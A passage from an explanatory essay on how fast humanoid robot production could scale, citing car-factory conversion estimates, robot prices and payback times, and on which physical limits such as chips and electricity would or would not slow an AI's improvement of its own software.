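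If output started at 35,000 robots a year and doubled annually, it would take more than 11 years to match the car industry's 90 million vehicles a year. A faster build-out would have to start with existing factories. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if companies converted them, as American carmakers did when they switched to making military planes in the Second World War. Tesla plans a small conversion of this kind, using its former Model S production lines for its humanoid robot, Optimus, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*.

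Prices are unlikely to stop a build-out if the robots work. Binder writes that Unitree sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for Optimus. He calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing labor that costs $30 an hour. That assumes the robot does useful work around the clock. At 40 hours a week, it would take 25 weeks, not counting electricity and repairs, which is still a very good return. The robot must also do the job as well as a person, which is a harder condition to meet and is directly in question because of the doubts about reliability.

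### What would slow the AI itself

Weak robot hands and long wear tests would hardly slow an AI's improvement of its own software, because that work runs on existing chips. An AI could go through several generations of better algorithms during a nine-month test of one set of robot fingers. Its research ability could therefore grow much faster than its effects on the physical world.

Computing also has physical limits. An AI that needs many more chips depends on slow chip production and on electricity from new power plants. Human workers directed by AI could speed up this construction before any robots could help, but they could not eliminate the delays.

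A shortage of robots could also limit the money for new chips. 80,000 Hours argues that without robots, the intelligence explosion would die down once disembodied intelligence was no longer useful. If a company already had the equivalent of 100 experts checking every small decision, another expert would add little, and a new chip might earn less than it cost. But this limit would apply only after AI had taken on an enormous amount of desk work, and an AI could still improve while running on existing chips.

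An AI could teach robots to fold shirts without most of these delays, because it could train a new policy on a few existing robots. Putting a shirt-folding robot in every home would take far longer, because manufacturers would have to build hundreds of millions of them.
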